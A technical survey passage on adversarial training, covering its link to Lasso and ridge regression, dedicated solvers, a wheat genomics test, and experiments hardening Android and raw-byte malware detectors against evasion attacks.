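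In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) used the records of 442 diabetes patients to show that ℓ∞ adversarial training and Lasso produced almost the same sequence of weights as the penalty grew stronger. ℓ2 training behaved much like ridge regression, except that a large enough ℓ2 budget makes every weight exactly zero, while ridge regression only shrinks the weights toward zero. The researchers also proved that ℓ∞ training gives a Lasso solution if the features have mean zero, the targets are positive and the weights are small enough, though no formula converts the attack budget ε into the matching Lasso penalty λ.

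When a linear model has more features than training examples, many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that, for every attack budget ε up to a certain threshold, adversarial training selects the perfect fit with the smallest norm (ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attack). Suppose, for example, that the only training example has y = 1 and an x of length 1, and that the weights are a·x, so the prediction is a. Under an ℓ2 attack, the square root of the loss is |1 − a| + ε|a|. For any ε above 1, the minimum is at a = 0. For any ε below 1, it is at a = 1, a perfect fit, so raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.9 does not change the learned weights.

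In simulations with 60 examples, this threshold rose as the number of features grew, so the same perfect fit protected against larger attacks. This benefit depends on minimizing a norm that matches the attacker's budget. If the developer picks the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm but the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget, the bound on the damage grows with the square root of the number of features.

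### A default budget

Lasso users normally choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the model on parts of the data with different values of λ, and keep the value that gives the best predictions on the parts left out. This can be unreliable with few samples. There is a theoretical formula for λ, but it depends on how noisy the targets are, which the user rarely knows.

Adversarial training avoids this problem because its main penalty term contains the mean of |r|. Noisier targets produce larger residuals and so a stronger penalty, without any change to ε. A developer can therefore compute a default budget from the features alone:

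1. Draw one random number from a standard normal distribution for each training example.
2. For each feature, multiply its values by these random numbers and add up the products. Take the largest absolute total.
3. Divide that by the sum of the absolute values of the random numbers.
4. Repeat many times and use the 95th percentile of the results as ε.

If the real targets were pure noise, training with this budget would set every weight to zero about 95% of the time. Multiplying the noise by ten would not change this, because the factor cancels in step 3.

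With d features and n examples, the default scales roughly as √(log d / n). Increasing the number of features from a thousand to a million raises it by only about 41%, while quadrupling the number of examples halves it.

The constant multiplying the ratio in step 3 is less well founded. The theorem that guarantees accurate predictions requires three times the ratio, but Ribeiro and colleagues found this too cautious in practice. They used half the ratio in a 2023 test on wheat and the full ratio in later work. The default spares users cross-validation, but the researchers chose it partly by trial and error.

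### Solvers for classification

Although the optimisation problem is convex, *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) described solving it as still quite inefficient and called for tailored solvers. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025) developed such solvers in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*.

For a linear classifier with labels y of +1 and −1, one FGSM step finds the worst ℓ∞ attack exactly, and further PGD steps add nothing. FGSM training is still slow, because ‖w‖₁ has a corner wherever a weight is zero, and gradient methods converge slowly on functions with corners. The 2025 solvers replace the penalty with an extra variable t. Leaving out a scaling constant, the problem becomes

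> minimise the mean of log(1 + exp(t − y(w·x))), subject to t ≥ ε‖w‖₁

A larger t always raises the loss, so at the solution t equals ε‖w‖₁ and the weights are the same as before. The function is now smooth, and the corners appear only in the constraint.

Each update takes an ordinary gradient step on w and t, then projects them onto the nearest pair that satisfies the constraint. This step projects the model's weights, whereas PGD projects an altered input. The projection shrinks all the weights by the same amount, stopping at zero, and raises t. With ε = 1, weights of 3, 1 and 0.2 and t = 0, the nearest permitted point has weights of 1.5, 0 and 0 and t = 1.5.

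Finding the right amount of shrinkage requires sorting the d weights, which takes on the order of d log d operations. For 55,067 features, that is under a million operations, compared with about 28 million for a gradient over 504 examples, so the projection should add little computing time. With an ℓ2 budget, the projection has a direct formula and needs no sorting.

The smooth version has much better guarantees on how quickly the loss approaches its minimum:

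| Method | Bound on remaining error after k steps | Steps needed to cut the bound 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM training | Proportional to 1/√k | 10,000 times as many |
| Smooth version, projected gradient descent | Proportional to 1/k | 100 times as many |
| Smooth version with momentum | Proportional to 1/k² | 10 times as many |

These are worst-case rates, but the new methods also converged faster than FGSM training in experiments. Versions that use one example per step were less practical because they project after every example, and the published code runs the projection in slow, unoptimised Python.

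The weights may not have settled even when the loss is close to its minimum. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) constructs a problem with two examples and two features in which a linear classifier can separate the classes even under attack. With a fixed step size, the distance between the direction of the weights and its limit shrinks only as ln(ln k) / ln k, where k is the number of steps. This ratio is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Data with more features than examples are usually separable, at least for small attack budgets, so such slow convergence could matter in genetics.

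### Repeated ridge regression

The extra variable does not give a smooth problem for squared loss, so Ribeiro and colleagues used an identity that turns the square of a sum into a sum of squares:

> (a + b)² = the minimum, over s between 0 and 1, of a²/s + b²/(1 − s)

For a = 2 and b = 1, the minimum is at s = 2/3, where the two parts are 6 and 3 and add up to 9. The same identity works for any number of terms, so the solver applies it to |r| and all the products ε|wⱼ|. Once the shares are fixed, what remains is ridge regression with a separate weight for each example and a separate penalty for each feature, which has an exact solution. The solver therefore alternates between two steps:

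1. It solves the weighted ridge regression.
2. It gives each example a weight of 1 + ε‖w‖₁/|r| and makes each feature's penalty inversely proportional to |wⱼ|.

A feature with a small weight receives a heavier penalty in the next round, which drives the weight towards zero. A tiny added constant prevents division by zero.

Each round takes little computation when there are few examples, because the solver can work with a matrix of 504 rows and columns instead of one with 55,067, which takes roughly 12,000 times fewer operations. When there are many examples and many features, the solver can use the conjugate gradient method to solve each ridge regression approximately. In one test, this approach came within 10⁻¹⁰ of the minimum loss in 100 iterations, while plain gradient descent on the exact attacked loss was 10⁻⁶ away after 10,000.

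*A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses the same reweighting method for a different task, summarising data with combinations of a few features.

### The wheat experiment

The largest test used 504 lines of wheat from a breeding population called MAGIC, and the task was to predict a continuous trait. The genome data cover 1.1 million positions and record whether each differs from a reference genome. Nearby positions tend to vary together, so the experiment used a reduced set of 55,067 positions, or about 109 features per line.

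With the new solver, training with the default ℓ∞ budget took less than five minutes, while CVXPY, a general-purpose tool for convex problems, had not converged after a day. The gap was much smaller on smaller problems. With 30,000 features, the new solver took 42 seconds, while CVXPY took 165 seconds with its default settings and 100 seconds with a commercial solver. The computation CVXPY needs per iteration grows with roughly the square of the number of features, so going from 30,000 to 55,067 should only about triple it. CVXPY therefore probably failed on the full problem because it converged poorly or ran out of memory, and the day-long run exaggerates the usual difference in speed.

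Adversarial training predicted about as well as cross-validated Lasso, as measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. Adversarial training had an R² of 0.35 (interquartile range 0.27 to 0.46 over resampled data), and Lasso had 0.38 (0.27 to 0.41). The ranges overlap too much to tell from this experiment which method is better.

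Lasso also penalises the weights, so this comparison does not measure the accuracy lost relative to unpenalised training. The earlier wheat test by Ribeiro and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. With 1,000 markers, both Lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training predicted clean data much better than the model with the smallest ℓ1 norm that fit the training data perfectly. All three performed similarly as the number of markers grew. Penalising the weights therefore improved clean accuracy or left it about the same. This is consistent with Javanmard and colleagues' finding that adversarial training reduces clean error when parameters outnumber examples.

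The main wheat task is regression, and there is less evidence about classification. On a yes-or-no trait from the same 504 wheat lines, adversarial training did significantly better than logistic regression. But the logistic regression used an untuned default penalty, and the argument for the default adversarial budget mostly does not apply to classification.

### Accuracy under attack

Ribeiro and colleagues tested robustness on seven smaller data sets, with an attacker who could change each feature by up to 0.2. The table gives R² for adversarial training with the default budget and for cross-validated Lasso.

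| Data set | Features | Clean, adversarial | Clean, Lasso | Attacked, adversarial | Attacked, Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone age | 8 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.18 | −0.37 |
| Diabetes progression | 10 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Diamond prices | 9 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| House prices | About 20 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Pollution and mortality | 15 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
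| US crime | 127 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Across the seven data sets, adversarial training lowered clean R² by about 0.02 on average and raised attacked R² by about 0.16. The gain in attacked R² ranged from 0.03 for diamonds to 0.55 for abalone. All seven data sets have more examples than features, so they provide no direct evidence about robustness in high dimensions.

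### Sparse weights and attacks on groups of features

Theory suggests that irrelevant features need not reduce accuracy much. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, studied ℓ∞ training when only s of the d true weights are non-zero. If the features are not too strongly correlated, the squared prediction error is at most a constant times

> s · log d / n

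No method can do much better in this setting. Quadrupling the number of examples cuts the new bound to a quarter, but only halves the earlier bound by Ribeiro and colleagues, which shrinks as 1/√n.

Xie and Huo also considered features that belong together, such as genes in one biological pathway. Their group-wise attacker can perturb all groups at once, with a separate ℓ2 limit for each. The resulting penalty is the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the groups' weights, which tends to remove whole groups from the model. If the relevant features lie in g of L groups and those g groups contain m features in total, the error bound is proportional to (m + g log L) / n.

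The experiment used synthetic data with 50 to 400 examples and 500 features, eight of them relevant. The features were divided into 125 groups of four, and the relevant ones filled exactly two groups. Leaving out constants and the division by n, the bound is 17.7 for group-wise training and 49.7 for ordinary ℓ∞ training. Group-wise training also had the lower error. However, its bound would be 70.6 if the eight relevant features were each in a different group, so a poor grouping could remove the advantage.

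### Kernel models, and budgets for prediction or defence

Kernel methods extend linear models to curved relationships by replacing each input with a long, possibly infinite, list of features computed from it and fitting a linear model to that list. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) let the attacker alter these features instead of the original input. The exact formula for the worst loss still holds, and repeated ridge regression still solves the problem. Every sufficiently small change to the input produces a permitted change in the features, so the training loss is an upper bound on the loss from such changes. Each round takes on the order of n³ operations for n examples, which suits data with few examples and many features, but the data sets tested had at most 127 features.

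These experiments also show how much the budget depends on its purpose. For prediction, the budget should shrink as 1/√n, because more data leave less need for a penalty. A defender's budget should stay fixed, since attackers do not become weaker when the developer collects more examples. On the abalone data, with an attacker who could change each original feature by up to 0.1, the results were:

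| Training method | Clean R² | Attacked R² |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | −0.16 |
| Adversarial, budget shrinking with n | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial, fixed budget of 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Adversarial, fixed budget of 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The budget chosen for prediction gave some robustness without reducing clean R², while the strongest defence reduced clean R² by a third. Training directly on altered inputs gave an R² of −0.11 under attack, but the comparison may be unfair because the paper gives that method's training budget as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another.

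A larger budget can also lower both clean and attacked R². On the US crime data, the clean R² was 0.45 and the attacked R² was 0.36 with the fixed budget of 0.1, compared with 0.65 and 0.44 with the shrinking budget.

The wheat result is therefore weak evidence about how much predictive performance a model loses when it is trained to resist an attacker. The perturbation budget was chosen to predict well, and the perturbations shift every yes-or-no marker by a fraction, which produces no real genome. Malware detectors do face attackers, and linear ones lose F1 when trained with large budgets.

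## Experiments on malware detectors that use lists of program features

Many malware detectors classify a program from a list of its features, without running it. For an Android app, the extraction software unpacks the installation file and writes out a string for each permission the app requests, each sensitive system function it calls, each web address in its code, and so on. The detector's developer collects the strings found in the training apps into a fixed vocabulary. Each app then becomes a vector with one position per vocabulary string, which holds a 1 if the app contains that string and a 0 if it doesn't.

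These vectors are long and almost all zeros. In DREBIN, the average app has ones in less than 0.01% of the positions. The vocabulary also goes out of date. Herzog and colleagues report that in Hypercube, a newer collection of apps from Google Play, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never occurred in the training year, so a vocabulary fixed in that year has no position for them.

Attackers mostly add features because removing one can break the malware. For example, a program that sends text messages to premium numbers needs permission to send them. Adding features works because most detectors treat some features as signs of a harmless app, and enough of these can outweigh the suspicious ones. However, Bostani and colleagues point out that a defender may be able to strip added manifest entries before classification, so attacks that edit only the manifest can look more dangerous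 than they are.

### Early experiments

In 2016, Grosse and colleagues tried a simple form of adversarial training. They generated 20, 100 or 250 adversarial examples against a trained network, mixed them with harmless apps and trained the network on the mix for one more epoch. For a network whose original training batches contained 30% malware, 100 examples reduced the attack success rate from 73% to 67%, but 250 raised it to 79%. With 50% malware, only the set of 250 helped, lowering the rate by one percentage point. These differences may be mostly chance, because a network with the same layers and 30% malware had an attack success rate of 63% in the main experiment, ten points below the 73% measured here before adversarial training.

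That method attacks the network only once, so it offers no protection against new examples made for the retrained network. Al-Dujaili and colleagues instead ran a 50-step inner attack at every update. They trained a network with three hidden layers on the API calls of Windows programs and compared several inner attacks. Two of these round each feature to 0 or 1 after the gradient steps, one using a fixed threshold and the other a random threshold for each feature. The others switch features on directly.

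The evasion rate in the table is the share of all malware that the detector labels harmless after an attack, including malware it would have missed anyway.

| Inner attack used in training | Clean accuracy | False-positive rate | Evasion by the same attack | Evasion by the most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 91.9% | 8.2% | – | 99.7% |
| Gradient steps, fixed rounding | 92.0% | 9.6% | 6.4% | 99.2% |
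| Gradient steps, random rounding | 91.3% | 11.8% | 5.9% | 35.0% |
| Several features per step | 92.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 68.4% |
| One feature per step | 91.6% | 9.1% | 7.9% | 99.5% |
| Method of Grosse and colleagues | 90.8% | 4.3% | 15.6% | 69.3% |

With random rounding, the detector missed less malware but raised more false alarms, so clean accuracy barely changed. It flagged 118 of every 1,000 harmless programs, compared with 82 for the standard network. Even the standard network's false-positive rate is far too high for everyday use, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much random rounding would harm performance on unmodified programs at a realistic alarm threshold.

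Every network resisted the attack it had trained on, but all but one remained very weak against some other attack. Random rounding did best, probably because it produced more varied examples. Training with it used about four times as many distinct malware vectors as standard training. Its protection also depends on a limit to how many features the attacker can change. Without that limit, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, evaded an Android detector trained with random rounding 99.45% of the time.

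### Over a thousand Android detectors

The early experiments each used one data set and one kind of classifier. Bostani and colleagues varied both in a project called Rubik, last revised in November 2025. They trained more than 1,000 models and ran over 3,000 evaluations on two collections of Android apps. DREBIN20 has about 150,000 apps from 2016 to 2018, and APIGraph has about 323,000 from 2012 to 2018. About 10% of the apps in each collection are malware.

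They described every app with two feature sets. The first, DREBIN, has about 1.5 million features on these newer apps, which they cut to the 10,000 most distinctive. The second, RAMDA, has only 379 features, most of which occur far more often than those in DREBIN. They trained a neural network, a decision tree and a linear support vector machine on each set.

The experiments used four attacks in turn as the inner attack. PGD and JSMA edit the feature vector directly. JSMA adds one feature at a time, much like the attack by Grosse and colleagues, and the detectors misclassify its examples with less confidence than those made by PGD. PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid make only changes that a working app could contain. PK-Greedy has full access to the detector and picks the most effective changes, while EvadeDroid uses only the detector's outputs. In the main comparison, the training program attacked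 half of the malware in each epoch.

The table shows F1 on unaltered DREBIN20 apps. The budget is the number of features that the attack could change.

| Features and classifier | Budget | Standard | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, neural network | 50 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| DREBIN, decision tree | 70 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| DREBIN, linear | 100 | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
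| RAMDA, neural network | 90 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| RAMDA, decision tree | 75 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| RAMDA, linear | 25 | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |

With DREBIN features and PGD, the linear model lost 13.5 points of F1, while the neural network gained 0.8. The unequal budgets do not explain this difference, because in another comparison the linear model fell to 76.2 with a budget of 65, while the network stayed at 88.9 with a larger budget of 80.

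A linear model has only one weight for each feature. Suppose that an app's suspicious features add 3 to its score and that a positive total means malware. If 100 harmless-looking features each have a weight of −0.05, an attacker who adds them all brings the total to −2. Training has to move those weights towards zero to resist this attack, but the model also uses them to recognise harmless apps. A neural network can learn to give weight to the harmless-looking features only when the suspicious ones are absent. Bostani and colleagues add that a linear model can lose earlier corrections when it adjusts to new adversarial examples, because every adjustment moves the whole decision boundary.

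Adversarial training lowered the linear model's F1 but raised its robust accuracy by 46.1 points against PK-Greedy and 49.0 against EvadeDroid. The neural network trained on JSMA gained 59.3 and 48.4 points with no loss of F1, although the attack budget was smaller, at 50 changes. For these features, the choice of classifier affected clean performance more than adversarial training did.

Training on realizable examples hardly affected F1, which changed by between −2.0 and +2.2 points across both feature sets, all three classifiers and both realizable attacks. Bostani and colleagues suggest that unrealizable examples push malware vectors into regions where no working malware exists, so that the detector loses accuracy on harmless apps without any benefit. In some cases, F1 apparently held steady because training changed the classifier very little. After training on PK-Greedy, the DREBIN linear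 model had gained only 9.7 points against that same attack, and the decision tree only 3.0.

Attacking a larger share of the malware in each epoch usually made networks more robust with little loss of F1, whereas linear models lost much more. Bostani and colleagues also raised the training budget from 100 changes to as many as 800, because 100 might be too few to explore 10,000 features, but the larger budgets alone brought small gains at best.

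### The effect of using fewer features

Adversarial training worked better with the short, dense RAMDA feature list than with DREBIN. For each list, Bostani and colleagues trained 20 networks on adversarial examples from JSMA, each with a different budget, and tested them against the PK-Greedy attack. Seventeen of the RAMDA networks and 12 of the DREBIN networks closed more than half of the gap between the standard network's robust accuracy and 100%.

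Their explanation is that the inner attack can test a larger share of the possible combinations when the feature list is short. An attacker who adds five features has about 63 billion combinations to choose from on a list of 379, and about 13 million times as many on a list of 10,000. The inner attack tries only a few combinations per app and epoch, so it leaves far more of them untested on the longer list. Dense features probably also help, because each one occurs in many apps and so affects many training examples.

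However, the standard network had a lower F1 with RAMDA features (82.8) than with DREBIN features (88.9), so a developer who switches from DREBIN to RAMDA loses 6.1 points before any adversarial training. The linear model on RAMDA lost a further 19.5 points under PGD training with a budget of only 25 changes. Twenty-five changes are 6.6% of the RAMDA list, whereas 100 changes are 1% of the DREBIN list, so an equal budget alters a much larger share of the shorter RAMDA list.

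This comparison also does not isolate the effect of the number of features. RAMDA uses hand-picked permissions, message types and sensitive system calls, while an automatic ranking selected the 10,000 DREBIN features. A cleaner test would cut the DREBIN list to 379 features and repeat the training.

Grosse and colleagues shortened DREBIN's feature list and found that this mostly made standard networks easier to fool. Their attack succeeded about 62% of the time against networks with the full list, but up to 99% of the time when they kept only the 233,727 features from the manifest. This cut was especially unhelpful because the attack could add only manifest features, so the cut removed the features that the attacker couldn't change. In another test, they ranked features by how much each reveals about whether an app is malicious. With the top 1,600 or fewer, the attack succeeded at least 70%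 of the time and needed to add about 12.5 features on average instead of 15. In one case, however, dropping the rarest features, which left 177,438, lowered the success rate by about 8%.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. When a standard network has fewer features, each one has more influence on the answer, so a few additions do more damage. The earlier calculation for linear scores gave the same result for attackers limited to changing a fixed number of features. Bostani and colleagues measured how much adversarial training improves on the standard network, and that improvement can be larger on a short list even if the standard network starts weaker. A developer who shortens the list without adversarial training may well make the detector less safe.

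### When protection does not transfer

Resistance to one attack can give no protection against another, even if both attacks produce working apps. The table shows how many points of robust accuracy the DREBIN20 networks gained over a standard network.

| Features | Attack used in training | Budget | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | PK-Greedy | 50 | 63.6 | 0.3 |
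| DREBIN | EvadeDroid | 80 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| DREBIN | JSMA | 50 | 59.3 | 48.4 |
| DREBIN | PGD | 50 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| RAMDA | PK-Greedy | 90 | 63.2 | 31.0 |
| RAMDA | EvadeDroid | 50 | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| RAMDA | JSMA | 50 | 51.2 | 65.4 |

The DREBIN network trained on PK-Greedy gained 63.6 points against that attack but only 0.3 against EvadeDroid, so anyone who tested it only with PK-Greedy would have badly overestimated its safety. Training on JSMA, whose feature vectors may not correspond to any real app, protected the DREBIN network much better overall.

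Surprisingly, the most realistic training examples gave the most useful protection only for RAMDA, where the network trained on EvadeDroid gained about 85 points against both attacks and lost half a point of F1. This was the project's best combination of robustness and clean performance, although the network's F1 of 82.3 is still well below the 88.9 of a standard network with DREBIN features.

To find out why, Bostani and colleagues counted how often each feature changed during training and during the later attack. On RAMDA, EvadeDroid often altered features in training that both attacks later used. They suggest that EvadeDroid's random search covers a small feature space more evenly than PK-Greedy, which follows the gradient towards a few weak points. They found no consistent link between a detector's robustness and the smoothness of its decision boundary.

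Networks trained on PGD were usually less robust to EvadeDroid than to PK-Greedy, even though EvadeDroid uses no information about the detector's internals. In image research, an attacker with full knowledge is normally the worst case, because they can make any change that a weaker attacker can. Malware attacks also differ in which pieces of code they can insert, so more knowledge of the detector does not make up for a poorer selection of code.

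The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because Bostani and colleagues used fixed random seeds instead of repeating each run. With budgets of 50, 55 and 60, the robust accuracy of a RAMDA decision tree was 58.1%, 18.8% and 49.2%, so a difference between two trees may be largely due to chance. The neural networks varied much less, at 55.7%, 58.6% and 57.8%, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap between 63.6 and 0.3 points.

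### The time needed for realizable examples

Realizable examples take far longer to make. PGD and JSMA took 0.002 to 0.09 seconds per example in Rubik, while PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid take more than 200 seconds if they modify the app itself. DREBIN20 has about 9,500 malicious training apps after the validation set is removed. Attacking half of them at 200 seconds each would take 11 days per epoch.

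Bostani and colleagues therefore worked out in advance which features each possible code change would add, then applied those additions to the feature vector without building the app. This cut the time to about one second per example. Training a network on PK-Greedy could still take around 15 hours per epoch. At one second each, 4,750 examples would take only 1.3 hours, so many examples must have taken longer, or training must have used more of them.

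Training took between 4 and 140 hours per model, and the whole project ran for more than six months on a machine with an A100 GPU and 32 processor cores. Testing every combination of settings would have required 26,880 models, so even a project of this size covers only a small part of the possible choices, and a single developer can try very few. By the pass-count formula, the 50-step training by Al-Dujaili and colleagues, which attacks half of each batch, takes about 26 times as much computing as standard training. This is a large increase but manageable for a small network.

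*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) used a similar shortcut for a different kind of input. Its detector, part of a commercial antivirus product, classifies reports of what a program did when it ran on an isolated test computer. Each report lists the files, registry keys, commands and system functions that the program used. The reports average about 70,000 characters and vary in length, so no standard vector of zeros and ones represents them.

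Their method, AutoRobust, trains a second program to attack the detector by trial and error. At each step, the attacking program chooses the kind of edit, the section of the report and the new text. It may add entries anywhere and replace most kinds of entry, such as file names, but it may not remove entries or replace system functions. When it changes a file name, it changes every occurrence of that name in the report. The developers then retrain the detector on the original and altered reports, and the attacking program starts again on the new version.

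The attack success rate fell from about 100% to about 0% after several rounds of adversarial training. One full training session took about 45 hours. Running a real program for 150 seconds after every edit would have taken about seven years, 1,360 times as long. Defenders can skip these runs because they need only a report that a real program could have produced, whereas an attacker has to build the program.

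The result applies only to the permitted edits and to attacks that the second program can find. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues proved that the detector's robustness equals one minus the success rate of the best possible attacking strategy. But trial-and-error learning is not guaranteed to find that strategy, so a measured success rate of 0% does not prove that the detector is secure. The malware also came from only three families, chosen because they show their malicious behaviour without an internet connection. These might be easier to detect under attack than the variety of malware that antivirus products are used against in practice.

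### Detectors whose score cannot fall

If attackers can only add features, a developer can rule out their attacks by making the detector monotone, which means that adding a feature never lowers its malware score. Any malware it detects will then stay detected whatever the attacker adds, and training needs no adversarial examples. However, a monotone detector cannot treat any feature as evidence that an app is harmless.

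Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce that price with a monotone detector called MalSets. It scores an app in four steps:

1. A general text encoder turns each feature string into a list of numbers. This also works for strings that never occurred in training.
2. A small neural network converts each list into 200 values, none of them negative.
3. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps only the highest value that any string in the app produced.
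4. It multiplies these maxima by weights that cannot be negative and adds them up.

Suppose there are only two positions, both with a weight of 1, and an app's strings produce (5, 0) and (1, 2). The maxima are 5 and 2, so the score is 7. Adding a string with values (0, 1) doesn't change the score, and adding one with (2, 4) raises it to 9. An ordinary linear detector might instead give the suspicious string a weight of 5 and each harmless one a weight of −1, so six harmless additions would be enough to hide it.

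The test used 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024. The detectors were trained on apps from the first year and then received labels for 400 new apps each month. The results cover the last 30 months. The strongest attacker had full knowledge of the detector and could insert up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps. However, Herzog and colleagues applied the fragments' known effects to the features instead of building each altered app. The table compares four types of detector with monotone versions of the same design.

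| Type of detector | Features | Ordinary F1, clean | Ordinary F1, attacked | Monotone F1, clean and attacked | Clean F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10,000 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted decision trees | 10,000 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Two-layer neural network | 10,000 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 65% |
| Network that keeps the maxima | 10,000 | 42.9 | 1.9 | 35.0 | 18% |
| Network that keeps the maxima (MalSets) | All strings | 48.1 | 2.3 | 38.4 | 20% |

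MalSets had an F1 of 38.4 on both clean and attacked apps. Without the restriction on its final weights, the same design scored 48.1 on clean apps and 2.3 on attacked apps. All the scores are far below those in Rubik, probably in large part because the apps kept changing during the test period. These scores are best compared with each other.

Herzog and colleagues cite a 2018 detector for Windows programs, built from monotone decision trees, whose developers also reported a loss, of about 13% in the detection rate. That figure is not directly comparable with the losses in the table, because F1 also depends on false alarms. Herzog and colleagues say MalSets has the smallest relative loss, which is true compared with the older designs. However, their own version with 10,000 features lost slightly less, and the linear detector lost fewer points (6.9 compared with 9.7). MalSets's advantage is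 that it starts from a much better ordinary detector.

A monotone detector must score a harmless app at least as high as a malicious one if the harmless app contains all of the malicious app's features. Longer feature lists help because they make this less likely. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of the malware with 10,000 features, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with all strings. Lengthening the list from 10,000 to 100,000 raised F1 by about 4 points for most monotone detectors but lowered it for the linear one. Using every string brought no further gain. One version of the network that keeps the maxima reached 40.5 with 100,000 fixed features, slightly more than MalSets.

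None of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison used min-max adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a monotone design loses more clean accuracy than adversarial training does. The nearest equivalent was a test that added attacked malware to the pool from which analysts chose the 400 apps to label each month. Some ordinary detectors became harder to evade after retraining. For the unrestricted version of MalSets, the attack success rate fell from 96.5% to 24.5% and F1 under attack rose to 36.7, close to the 38.4 of MalSets. The attackers in that test stopped as soon as an app passed as harmless, which left it near the decision boundary, where analysts were likely to select it. When they continued until the detector classified the app as harmless with high confidence, the F1 of the unrestricted version dropped to 30.3, while that of MalSets stayed at 38.4. Retraining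 did not help the linear DREBIN detector, which the attack still evaded every time.

The guarantee covers only added features. If adding a feature can never lower the score, removing one can never raise it, so an attacker who deletes or disguises a suspicious string may still escape detection. Herzog and colleagues did not test removal or obfuscation, and they regard removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem for attackers. MalSets also does not protect against an attacker who tampers with the training data, for example by adding malicious features to harmless apps. Adversarial training can at least include removals in its inner attack, if the developer knows which ones leave the malware working.

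## Experiments on malware detectors that read raw bytes

A raw-byte detector reads the program file itself rather than a list of features, and learns from labelled files which byte patterns suggest malware. The best-known design, MalConv, is a small convolutional network with about a million weights that reads the first 2 MB of a file. Adversarial training is possible for such a network, but the inner attack takes far longer than for images or feature lists.

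### Why each adversarial example takes so long

An altered program must still do what the original did, because malware that crashes is useless to the attacker. Adding 1 to a byte of machine code can produce a different instruction, and one wrong byte can stop the program from running. But nobody looks at a program's bytes. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that a large change is therefore hardly worse for the attacker than a small one.

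Lucas and colleagues studied three attacks. The replacement attack (IPR) swaps instructions for equivalent ones. The displacement attack (Disp) moves pieces of code elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing. The appending attack (Kreuk) adds bytes to the end of the file, where they never run.

The gradient shows which byte values would make a file look harmless, but most of those values would break the file. For replacement and displacement, the attack software has to recover the program's instructions, go through them function by function, find edits that preserve the program's behaviour, and keep those that push the detector towards the wrong answer. Each pass through the program is one iteration, and a full-strength attack can take up to 200 iterations. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* gives average times of 908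 seconds per example for replacement, 487 for displacement and about 5 for appending, which needs little analysis of the code.

The faster training methods for images rely on gradient steps that edit the input directly, so they don't help here. The shortcut for realizable Android examples, which adds a code change's known effects to the feature vector, doesn't help either, because the bytes are the features and the defender has to edit the file.

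### Adversarial training on working programs

For their 2023 experiments, Lucas and colleagues used 278,316 Windows programs, about half of them malicious. They labelled a file malicious if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged it and harmless if none did. They left out all other files, which probably made the task easier than real detection. They started from a MalConv network with standard training and trained it for up to 55,000 more batches, about one pass through the training data. Each batch had four unaltered files and four adversarial examples.

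To save time, training used only one to ten iterations of the replacement and displacement attacks. The test attacks ran for up to 200 iterations and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the network. They were applied to 100 malicious files that the original network detected with high confidence. An attack succeeded if it pushed a file's score below the threshold that gave the detector a 0.1% false positive rate.

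In the best case, training on displacement examples cut that attack's success rate from 90% to 5%. Training on replacement examples cut the replacement attack's success rate from 26% to 6%, and training on appending examples cut the appending attack's from 84% to 30%. Training on one attack gave weaker protection against the others. Networks trained on replacement examples still missed 81% of displacement attacks and 83% of appending attacks on average. A network trained on all three did better overall, with success rates of 14% for displacement, 13% for replacement and 21% for appending. It also correctly classified 49% of files changed by edits it had not trained on, compared with 23% for the standard network.

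The standard network detected 96.1% of unaltered malware at a 0.1% false positive rate. The table shows this detection rate during adversarial training. The first two rows are averages over several attack settings.

| Attack used in training | After 10,000 batches | After 25,000 | After 55,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 92.4% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| Displacement | 89.8% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Appending, up to 1% of file size | 84.4% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
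| All three | 83.8% | 89.1% | 91.2% |

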